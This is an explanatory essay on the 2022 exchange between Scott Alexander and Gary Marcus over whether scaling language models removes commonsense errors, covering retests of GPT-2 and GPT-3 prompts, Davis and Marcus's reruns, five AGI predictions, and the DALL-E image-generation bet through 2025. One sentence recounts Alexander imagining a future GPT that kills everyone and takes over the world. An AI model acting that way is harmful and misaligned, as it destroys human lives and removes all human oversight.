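# The 2022 exchange between Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus on whether larger AI models stop making errors

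## Marcus's lists of errors and Alexander's retest, 2020 to June 2022

In June 2022 the American writers Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus published two essays each, arguing over whether AI programs would stop making silly mistakes as they got larger. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of two AI companies. Alexander expected larger programs to stop making the mistakes that critics kept pointing out. Marcus thought the mistakes came from something missing in the design, which making the programs larger would not fix.

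Most of the evidence concerned GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models from OpenAI. A language model calculates which words are likely to follow a piece of text, called the prompt. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The added words are called the completion. The model calculates the likelihoods with a neural network, which OpenAI trains to predict large amounts of existing text by adjusting the network's numbers, or parameters. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice of word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt gives the same completion. At 0.7 two runs can differ considerably, which matters for this dispute.

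Scaling a model means making it larger and training it on more data with more computation, without otherwise changing its design. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

### The 2020 lists

Marcus criticised GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient on 25 January 2020. He treated the model as a test of an idea he traced to John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience and needs hardly any built-in structure. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that "prediction does not equal understanding". A person who hears a story keeps track of where its people and objects are and what has happened to them, and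 works out what follows. He and others call this internal representation a world model, and he thought GPT-2 had none.

Marcus's evidence was a list of prompts that a small child could finish. Given two trophies on a table and then one more, GPT-2 put the total at "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" Given four plates with one cookie on each, it put the total at "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It could match Athens with Greek and Shanghai with Mandarin, but for smaller places it produced "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent Creole" and "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent Spanish". It got one of five such places right. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented the month before. He concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches. A few weeks later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) described the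 approach he preferred, a hybrid system built around explicit knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models.

GPT-3 had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, but Marcus was no more impressed. On 22 August 2020, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published an article in MIT Technology Review (Marcus and Davis, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*) that listed six failures, each in a different kind of reasoning. In one, a thirsty narrator with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to "cut the door in half and remove the top half". In a third, the narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's. Asked where the clothes were, GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

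Marcus and Davis explained the death by grape juice as word association. They argued that the model added a death because sentences about someone drinking something they can't smell tend to come before poisonings, and that it never worked out whether the mixture was dangerous. They granted that more data made the language more fluent but denied that it made the system trustworthy.

Marcus and Davis also published their full results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. He made 157 runs of about 80 prompts, running most prompts once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had written the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI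 Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those that the game handled well. They urged researchers not to use the collection to measure progress.

### Alexander's retest

Alexander came to Marcus's lists through a bet about image generation. He had written a post about how DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, muddled his requests for stained-glass designs, and had guessed that a few months of research would fix most of the problems. A commenter named Vitor disagreed, and the two made a bet. Alexander explained his reasons for betting in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, on Astral Codex Ten.

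Alexander described a cycle. A company releases an AI that does amazing things. Somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks need true intelligence, while the AI only matches patterns. Months or years later, a bigger pattern-matcher does the tasks without trouble. The critics then make the same argument about slightly harder tasks.

To illustrate the cycle, Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and ran them, word for word, on what he described only as the latest OpenAI language model, "an advanced version of GPT-3". Five completions were clearly right, including those that gave the totals as three trophies and four cookies and had the person from Mykonos speaking Greek. Two more were debatable, so he scored the model at between five and seven out of nine. He then retested the six failures from the Technology Review article.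 The new completions included taking the legs off the table and placing the clothes at the dry cleaner's. He gave the model four out of six, plus half a point for a prompt about a lawyer whose only clean garment is a stylish bathing suit. That completion had the lawyer wear it to court, but added that this "would not be appropriate court attire" and included an apology to the judge.

Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the prompts. He argued that a native English speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, would never tell another English speaker, in English, that they are fluent in it. Someone who mentions growing up there and then boasts of a language probably means a different one, and in the model's completion the speaker went on to call herself a proud Latina. When Alexander rewrote the prompt to ask for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.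 A prompt about keys left in a pub needed more than one rewording. In the completion of the original prompt, the keys were "now in my purse", and after a first rewording they were gone by morning. The model placed them on the table in the bar only when he asked a direct question.

Marcus and Davis had anticipated this defence two years earlier. They had got GPT-3 to call the grape juice safe by wrapping the story in a long multiple-choice question, but complained that a user has "no way of knowing in advance which formulations" will work. Both points seem right. A successful rewording is decent evidence that the model has the information somewhere, but if users have to hunt for that rewording, that is decent evidence that nobody should rely on the model. Alexander's defence of the Trenton answer is better than his defence of the keys answer, because it explains why the original completion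 was a sensible continuation, whereas with the keys he reworded the prompt until he got the answer he wanted.

Alexander generalized from a short track record, in which each example Marcus gave of an AI error had stopped being one "within a year or two". He did not claim to have refuted Marcus. He imagined an improved ELIZA, the keyword-matching chatbot of 1966, whose makers fix each complaint in turn. It would get less stupid every year and still have nothing like human intelligence, and he allowed that GPT might be in the same position. In his next essay, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* on Astral Codex Ten, he narrowed his main point further, to a prediction that the next update would fix certain minor problems with DALL-E.

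### Marcus's reply and the rerun

Marcus answered almost at once, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* Alexander's essay probably went up on 6 June 2022, American time, and the reply on 7 June. The *Gary Marcus* page of the Astral Codex Ten archive, an unofficial index of the blog, lists the essay under 7 June. But Marcus wrote that it had appeared "yesterday", and *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022), dated 7 June, mentions both pieces.

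Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was "genuinely better" than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he argued that its errors still fell into the same categories he and Davis had listed: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. In his view, particular strings of words got fixed, but the general kinds of error remained because the model still had no cognitive model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 within a day.

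He also explained why he and Davis had never meant the particular strings to be strong evidence. OpenAI had put off his requests for access in 2020 and did not open GPT-3 to everyone until November 2021. With about 150 runs on someone else's account, they could form a good hunch about where the model was weak, but could not make sure that each example was reliable.

The reply also raised the possibility that OpenAI had added his examples to the training data. Researchers call this data contamination. If a model has trained on a test question or a close copy, a right answer is only weak evidence of its ability. Alexander had checked for this by trying a similar example alongside each original. He reported no sign of cheating but did not publish the variants. The 2022 model's answers are also evidence against large-scale contamination. In one story, a friend wants to buy a child a toy top that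 the child already owns. The Technology Review article had given the intended ending, "He will make you take it back," but in Alexander's test the model still got it wrong, writing "He will like a bottom."

Marcus's claim about kinds of error is harder to test than Alexander's claim about lists. The failures Marcus can still find show that errors exist, but not how common they are. A model could err less every year while a determined critic kept finding new examples. Davis was finding many that month. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), he posted another batch of examples, nearly all from late May and early June, which he called "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He had left out about ten runs of one story because GPT-3 got them right.

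Davis and Marcus tried to supply the missing error rate by running 80 of their 2020 prompts through the current GPT-3, once each at temperature 0.7, and grading the results themselves. They counted an answer as a success only if it had no content errors and no significant style errors. They found 40 successes (50%), 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, compared with 71 successes in 157 tests (45%) in 2020. They agreed that bizarre answers had become rarer and errors subtler, but judged the improvement on this set to be slight. GPT-3 did worse on some prompts than it had in 2020. In one, two of six frogs leave a log and three more join. GPT-3 correctly gave the total as seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

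### What the numbers can bear

Davis and Marcus rightly objected that Alexander retested only prompts that the older model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. How much this matters depends on how random the failures were. Suppose that the model had not changed and got each of the six Technology Review prompts right half the time, by chance. After failing all six, it would get three right on average when retested, and it would get four or more right about 34% of the time (22 of 64 equally likely outcomes). Alexander's score of four and a half out of six is therefore weak evidence that the model had improved.

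The 2020 records show that GPT-3 could fail a prompt in one run and pass it in another. It failed the table prompt at temperature 0 but passed it at 0.7, where it proposed taking the table apart. It passed a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette at temperature 0 but failed it at 0.7. The article printed the failure in each case. Two of the four errors that were clearly fixed in Alexander's retest were therefore on prompts that the old model had already passed in another run. The grape juice prompt is better evidence for Alexander, because the old model had failed it in all four runs.

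Alexander's retest of the GPT-2 prompts is more convincing. If GPT-2 got such questions right about a fifth of the time, as its score on Marcus's pilot benchmark suggests, a model no better than GPT-2 would get five or more of the nine right only about 2% of the time. This figure is rough because the benchmark used different questions, but chance seems an unlikely explanation, and Marcus did not offer it.

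The rerun's samples were so small that the five-point gain has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, which makes it compatible with anything from a modest decline to a solid improvement. Davis and Marcus were also using the collection for the purpose they had warned others against in 2020.

Moreover, their 45% mixes two temperatures, while the 2022 run used only one. Separating the 2020 labels by setting changes the picture:

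| Run | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, both settings | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| 2020, temperature 0 | 82 | 48 (59%) | 29 (35%) | 5 (6%) |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 75 | 23 (31%) | 41 (55%) | 11 (15%) |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

At the setting closest to the one used in 2022, the success rate rose from 31% to 50%. This 19-point gain has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 runs at 0.7 also changed two other settings, and many of the prompts are nearly identical. Still, it suggests more progress than Davis and Marcus reported.

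The grading probably also hid some of the improvement. In 2020 the graders did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating the prompt, but in 2022 they marked two such answers as flawed. Many of the 2022 completions also ran on for several paragraphs, which gave them more chances to include errors. The graders marked one story about adopting a dog as a failure, though they wrote that it was "Doing great" until its last clause, which made the dog the best friend of a girl who was allergic to it.

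### Whether the retest tested size

Alexander credited size in his title and called the model he used "bigger", but he didn't give its name or number of parameters. Davis and Marcus reported using text-davinci-002. Alexander very likely used the same model, since their completion for the lawyer in the bathing suit opens with the same fifteen words as his, apart from "attire for court" in place of "court attire".

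OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, unlike the GPT-3 of 2020. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the approach in March 2022 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced the InstructGPT models. They first trained GPT-3 further on answers that people had written to sample prompts. They then had people rank the model's outputs, and used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, to push it towards the outputs that people preferred. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The comparison didn't measure common sense, but it shows that OpenAI could substantially change a model's answers without making the model larger.

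Alexander's comparison between the GPT-3 of 2020 and its 2022 successor therefore provides little evidence about scaling. His comparison with GPT-2 involves a hundredfold increase in size, but it also involves the tuning, and his retest does not separate the two. The tuning directly affects the errors he was scoring, because a model that only continues text may follow a question with some other remark, whereas one tuned on instructions tends to answer it.

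GPT-2 failed the question about the clothes at the dry cleaner's, and GPT-3, with a hundred times the parameters, also failed it in August 2020. The instruction-tuned model of 2022 answered it correctly both for Alexander and for Davis and Marcus. For this one question, the increase in size did not remove the error, but a later change by OpenAI did.

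## Whether scale alone could reach human reasoning: the second round, June 2022

Alexander declined Marcus's bet about breaking GPT-4, because he also expected Marcus and Davis to find plenty of errors in it. Their larger disagreement was over the scaling hypothesis, the view that GPT-like models keep gaining abilities as they grow, perhaps until they reason as well as people do. Alexander defended a version of it later that week in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten.

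### Size and the brain

Alexander began by arguing that the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are little evidence about much larger models. He rounded GPT-2 to 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 to 100 billion. Nobody can responsibly give an equivalent number for the human brain, he wrote, but "the irresponsible answer is 100 trillion". By that figure, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned poorly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how Marcus concluded from this progression that no such model would ever match the brain.

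Alexander then imagined a benchmark of every reasoning problem one might put to a person, on which GPT-2 scored 20% and GPT-3 scored 40%. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, and Alexander thought Marcus could not name any kind of problem that GPTs would never solve. Alexander therefore asked why some later GPT shouldn't reach 100%.

This argument counts against the view that GPT-3's failures settled the matter, but it is a much weaker reason to expect success, because many different curves pass through two points. If each generation gained half as many points as the one before, the scores would run 20, 40, 50, 55 and never pass 60. Even steady progress would fall short of 100%. In Alexander's example, a hundredfold increase in parameters adds 20 points, so the remaining thousandfold increase would add about 30, and a brain-sized GPT would score about 70%. He made up the scores,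 so this isn't a forecast, but the size comparison supports the hope of 100% less than it first appears to.

### World models as deep pattern-matching

Alexander took Marcus to believe that people have a specific skill, world-modelling, which GPT lacks. On that view, even a GPT that answered every question correctly would be working like a giant lookup table. Alexander doubted that world-modelling is a separate skill in people. He suggested that the brain begins by predicting simple patterns and builds up layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some of the layers behave roughly like formal logic. A world model would then be one of the deepest kinds of pattern-matching, and a network might develop one by getting bigger, without anyone designing it to.

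Alexander's evidence came mostly from people who reason badly. He put Marcus's questions to "the local five-year-old", who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. Those percentages match 11 and 9.5 points out of 15, the number of prompts in his two retests, so the child probably scored 1.5 points higher. That is too little evidence to rank GPT-3 against children, but one child is enough for what Alexander mainly needed, an example of someone who has some understanding of the world and still fails many of these questions.

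He also quoted interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one of them that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The peasant said he had seen only black bears and would not talk about things he hadn't seen. Another, told that Germany has no camels, still thought a large German city ought to have some. Scott Alexander concluded that people acquire the ability to solve logic problems from a culture with a tradition of abstract thought, rather than starting out with it.

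The interviews support that conclusion, but they don't show that the peasants lacked a world model. The answer about camels relies on a sensible idea of what large cities contain. The answer about bears relies on a rule about testimony, since the same peasant would have believed an old man who had been there and seen one. Neither peasant would reason from the stated premises alone. This helps Alexander against Marcus's lists, because it means someone can fail a word problem for reasons other than a missing world model, but it gives no reason to think GPT-3 had a world model.

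The rest of this evidence is weaker. Alexander predicted that people would do badly on Marcus's questions while dreaming, but he had not tested anyone. He offered one of his own dreams, in which his bride failed to appear and he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests. He also quoted at length an anonymous post from the message board 4chan, whose author claimed to have done research on prisoners and found that most people with an IQ below 90 cannot follow a "what if" question. The post should carry no weight, since Alexander admitted that he had no proof of who wrote it, though he thought it fitted some of his own experience of examining patients.

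Alexander also made two arguments from biology. When part of a brain dies, another part can often take over its work, and most people's brains use the same area for reading, although writing is too recent for that area to have evolved for it. He inferred that much of the brain starts as a fairly uniform mass of neurons, which training shapes, and he thought artificial networks were similar. He also argued that the about 5 million years separating people from chimpanzees were enough for evolution to produce a larger brain, but probably not a fundamentally new design.

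Both arguments are about brains that evolution had already been shaping for hundreds of millions of years. They suggest that enlarging a good design can bring large gains, but they don't settle whether GPT-3's design was good enough. Even among animals, size isn't sufficient, since elephants have larger brains than people. Alexander granted that the brain has much built-in structure, and he was unsure of his whole account, writing, "I'm honestly close to 50-50 here."

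Alexander allowed that his account might be wrong, but suggested that language models might become powerful even if they don't think as people do. He imagined a future GPT that kills everyone and takes over the world, and alien archaeologists who later decide that it never showed true intelligence because it had only matched patterns in the careers of Alexander the Great and Caesar. He also recalled that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster might find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue, the program that eventually did so, could not even play checkers. If models can become powerful without thinking as people do, Marcus's question about understanding is less urgent, but that possibility adds no evidence that scaling will work.

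### Marcus's answer

Marcus replied within days in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, objecting first to the word "prove". He quoted Alexander as writing that Marcus thought GPT's failures prove purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus said he had claimed only that they were evidence of this. Alexander's essay now reads "provide evidence". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, Alexander had meant "prove" colloquially and changed it when Marcus complained.

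Marcus argued that the scaling hypothesis had already had a very good test, with a larger budget than all but a handful of projects in history. Since the resulting systems still made silly errors, he thought researchers should seriously consider alternatives. This is a reasonable argument about how to spend research money next. It is less persuasive about what scaling can eventually achieve, because the amount already spent doesn't show how much larger models would need to be. If Alexander's irresponsible figure was anywhere near right, the hypothesis had barely been tested.

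Marcus also complained that Alexander made him look like a lone crusader. He listed others with similar concerns, including the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell, who stressed the need to represent meaning, and Judea Pearl, who thought that current models did not understand cause and effect. Yann LeCun, Meta's leading AI scientist and often Marcus's opponent, agreed with him that scale alone was unlikely to be enough. Abeba Birhane, also on the list, had instead criticised the objectionable material in training data scraped from the web, and a reader replied under the essay that a model could be both prejudiced and very intelligent. Alexander said he was arguing with Marcus because Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days.

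Marcus responded to Luria's peasants and other examples of human failure by arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should improve on people where people are weak. People are bad at arithmetic, he said, but nobody can claim to have built an AGI if the machine makes arithmetic errors. This partly misses Alexander's point that errors don't prove the absence of a world model. It also fits poorly with *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, where Marcus had recently defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Although he presumably didn't mean the reliability of a five-year-old, human reliability is good enough by that definition.

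Marcus's newest evidence was BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks released that week. It grew to 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and covers subjects from biology to logic puzzles and social bias. Marcus reported that many abilities improved with scale but others did not, and he called the latter "the wall". He emphasised a line in the BIG-bench paper's conclusion, which said that further progress "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone".

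The best models averaged under 20 on a scale where 100 meant very good performance and human experts were expected to score close to 100, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). Another group of researchers later picked out 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, a subset called BIG-Bench Hard. But low scores in 2022 show only how far the models had to go. Evidence of a limit to scaling would have to come from how scores change with model size, and even a task on which scores are flat across the sizes tested may still improve at a larger one. GPT-4 later matched or beat people on 17 of those 23 tasks.

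A model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) specifies that GPT-3 and other large models fell short of the average person on BIG-Bench Hard "when asked directly". Marcus had noted in his first reply that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt significantly improved GPT-3's results on some problem-solving benchmarks, with no change in its size. He wasn't impressed, because the method had failed the first time Davis tried it. Asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, GPT-3 reasoned step by step and answered nine months.

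### The five predictions

Alexander ended his essay with five predictions. The last three concern AGI and a possible paradigm shift, meaning a change in how researchers build AI that goes beyond scaling. The fourth is about the shift Marcus wanted, towards neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus gave figures that can be compared with the last two predictions.

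| | Alexander's prediction | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before 2030, someone releases a deep-learning-based language model that is significantly better than the best of June 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Basically agreed |
| 2 | Before 2030, someone releases such a model that makes few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems (for example, it might beat a ten-year-old) | 66% | No figure |
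| 3 | When something arrives that most people agree is AGI, by Marcus's definition or by common sense, it is in some important way a descendant of the deep learning that produced GPT-3 | 90% | No figure |
| 4 | As in 3, and the AGI includes no further paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems of Marcus's kind; other paradigm shifts are allowed | 66% | 20% |
| 5 | The AGI includes no further paradigm shift at all, beyond the minimum needed to handle more than short text, such as sensors, actuators and larger attention windows; it differs from the AIs of 2022 not much more than they differ from those of 2015 | 40% | 10% |

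Marcus gave probabilities for the opposite outcomes. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, against Alexander's 60%, and the chance that symbol manipulation has to be part of the mix at 80%, against Alexander's 34%. He got Alexander's numbers by subtracting 40% and 66% from 100%. The second subtraction slightly overstates their agreement, because prediction 4 includes prediction 3 and so also fails if AGI does not descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, which Alexander thought 10% likely. Alexander's numbers give a 40% chance of AGI with no further shift, 24% with a neurosymbolic shift, 26% with another kind of shift, and 10% for AGI from a different approach. His probability for Marcus's favoured outcome was therefore between 24% and 34%.

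Marcus also put the odds of reaching both AGI and "reliable, no-goof reasoning" at under 20% if researchers only scaled up existing kinds of network. His 10% estimate for AGI without a paradigm shift is consistent with that.

So both men thought a further paradigm shift more likely than not. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had been part of an email discussion with both of them, wrote in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) that despite the difference in rhetoric, their actual probabilities "differed much more modestly". He was right about the fifth prediction, at least compared with the tone of the essays, but the gap on the fourth is wide. Alexander thought AGI would probably do without Marcus's symbols, and Marcus gave that a one-in-five chance.

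The figures also concern slightly different questions, because Alexander was predicting what the first AGI would contain and Marcus was estimating what AGI would need. Engineers might add a symbolic component because it is cheaper, even if a larger network would have worked without it. Alexander's fourth prediction would then be wrong, but Marcus would not have been right about the limits of scale.

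### Bets without terms

Marcus took on the fourth and fifth predictions, writing, "So Scott, challenge accepted." He and Alexander seem never to have agreed on stakes or terms. Alexander listed both pairs of probabilities in the open thread, mentioned no money, and said he would stop the exchange immediately.

Accepting the fifth bet means little without odds. At even stakes, Alexander would have expected to lose, since he gave himself only a 40% chance. If Marcus had put up three dollars for each of Alexander's, both would have expected to profit by their own estimates. The fourth bet was simpler because each man expected to win it at even stakes.

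Marcus had set specific terms for a bet in his letter to Musk. He offered to stake $100,000 on five tasks that he thought AI would not manage in 2029, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, and said Musk would win if AI managed at least three. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) also describes a bet on a list of tasks with a deadline. In contrast, the fourth and fifth predictions have no date, and nobody can settle them until most people agree that AGI has arrived.

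Even then, the two could disagree over the wording. Marcus pointed out that "deep-learning-based" might cover a hybrid in which deep learning was one mechanism among a dozen, and he found "descendant" just as loose. If the first AGI were half language model and half something like Cyc, a large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, Alexander could call it a descendant of GPT-3 and Marcus could call it a victory for symbolic AI.

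Marcus defined "paradigm shift" using a proposal by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a researcher at Edinburgh, who had summed up the current way of building AI in a tweet. Anything outside that description would count as a shift. Marcus's own shorthand for the existing methods was scaling plus three established neural network designs: convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, which GPT uses. He would certainly count a system that combined a language model with other components, such as a memory for storing and retrieving symbolic statements. A reader promptly asked whether Memorizing Transformers, a published design that already gave a transformer an external memory, was a paradigm shift.

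Alexander's fifth prediction sets a much looser standard, because it allows about as much change as AI had undergone between 2015 and 2022. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counted it among the landmark discoveries, along with the later methods of training chatbots and of having models reason at length before they answer. An invention as important as the transformer could therefore fit within the second half of his prediction, even though it would clearly be a paradigm shift under Marcus's definition and the first half rules out any further paradigm shift.

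The fourth prediction is also loosely defined. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Marcus argues that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. If ordinary program code around a language model is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, Marcus could easily win the fourth bet. But Alexander had specified a paradigm shift that centres on such additions, which is harder to satisfy.

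Aaronson had urged Marcus to name tasks on which even a "GPT-10" would do poorly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus repeated a promise he had made to Miceli-Barone in May. He would post a YouTube video admitting that he was wrong if GPT-10 was just like GPT-3, only bigger, and could take in whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives, and "tell us when to laugh". This is the clearest test of scale alone that Alexander or Marcus offered, but GPT-3 handled only text, so a model that watches films would need at least one addition, and Marcus's promise allows "no extra bells and whistles". Alexander's fifth prediction explicitly allows new sensors.

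### A theory of the mind or a way to build AI

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the argument conflated two questions: whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI. An aeroplane can outperform a bird without flying the way a bird does, and an AI system might similarly match people by other means. Aaronson published Pinker's essay on his blog on 27 June 2022, with his own response and Pinker's reply.

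On whether the human mind works like GPT, Pinker's evidence came from how children learn language rather than from a list of GPT's errors. GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, which he estimated at roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Children also need a social setting, since hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. This evidence would still hold if a larger GPT made no silly mistakes, so such a model would not show that human language works like GPT. Pinker also doubted that scaling would remove the mistakes, for the reasons Marcus and Davis had given.

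Under his distinction, the child, the peasants and the dream in Alexander's essay concern how people think, while the predictions about AGI are almost entirely about engineering. Alexander could be wrong about the brain and still be right on all five predictions. Marcus's case divides the same way, since the lack of a world model might make GPT a poor theory of the mind without preventing engineers from making it reliable. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell still insists on the question of how people think. She acknowledges that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but denies that seeming to understand language amounts to understanding it as people do.

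Pinker also rejected the idea of AGI, arguing that intelligence is a set of mechanisms for reaching particular goals in particular environments and that "general intelligence" has no clear meaning. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition either, but he thought nearly anyone would recognise a machine as superintelligent if it said whatever Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that current AI was not heading towards a simulated Einstein, and that Einstein himself was no genius in many areas.

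## The bet on image generators, 2022 to 2026

Alexander's bet with the commenter Vitor had a deadline, a stake and a judge, whereas his predictions about AGI had no deadline. The bet concerned compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts and the relations between them. DALL-E 2, the image generator that had muddled Alexander's stained-glass designs, was bad at this. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) called the generator's images "extremely impressive" but its compositionality "particularly problematic".

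### Why DALL-E 2 mixed up objects and properties

OpenAI had published a likely explanation two months before the bet, in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022). DALL-E 2 is built around CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture or a caption into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. CLIP is trained to bring the embedding of a picture closer to that of its caption. DALL-E 2 first uses the caption to predict the embedding of a matching picture. A second network, the decoder, then starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits the embedding, a method known as diffusion.

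Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the embedding does not record which property belongs to which object. When they converted pictures to embeddings and had the decoder rebuild the pictures, the colours of two objects were sometimes swapped. A likely reason is that CLIP can usually match a picture to its caption by detecting a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick, without identifying who is wearing the lipstick. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) found that CLIP did no better than chance on tests of matching properties to objects.

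OpenAI also gave the decoder the caption directly, hoping this would help it link properties to objects, but it made little difference. GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that did not rely on CLIP embeddings, was somewhat better at drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube. At least part of DALL-E 2's trouble therefore came from its reliance on CLIP embeddings.

### The terms

Alexander had guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of the problems. Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal world model and called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. They agreed that on 1 June 2025 Alexander would pick the best image model either of them could get access to and give it five prompts:

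1. a stained-glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
2. an oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
3. digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
5. pixel art of a cathedral in which a farmer holds a red basketball

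The model would generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern would settle any disagreement. The loser would pay $100, according to the terms Alexander reprinted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), where he also asked Vitor for the money. A page by Surge AI, which employs people to evaluate AI output, puts the stake at $3,000, which appears to be a mistake. Marcus was not a party to the bet.

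Allowing ten tries makes the test lenient, because a model that draws a scene correctly only 7% of the time has about an even chance of getting it right at least once in ten. Marcus and colleagues had pointed out that judging a system by its best result in ten is reasonable if an artist will choose among the drafts, but not if people must trust the system when safety is at stake.

### From 0 to 5 out of 5

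| Images from | Model | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same images | 1/5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0/5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4/5 | The user who ran the prompts |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander |
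| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He thought Google's Imagen had succeeded with the cat, the llama and the basketball, while another Google model, Parti, had succeeded with two images and Stable Diffusion with none. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced all the people in the prompts with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat. He took the result as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so he also thought AI had probably reached this level before he made the bet.

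Surge AI showed the images to ten raters. Nine approved the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best picture of the llama, and some doubted that the globe on its rear was a bell. Nobody saw lipstick on the fox or thought any robot looked like a farmer, and the raven prompt failed too. In a separate blind comparison, Surge's raters preferred DALL-E's pictures to Imagen's on two of the five prompts. The terms required every detail to be right, so the raters' verdict was fair. Alexander accepted it, and the *Edwin Chen* page of the Astral Codex Ten archive includes his retraction and his apology to Vitor.

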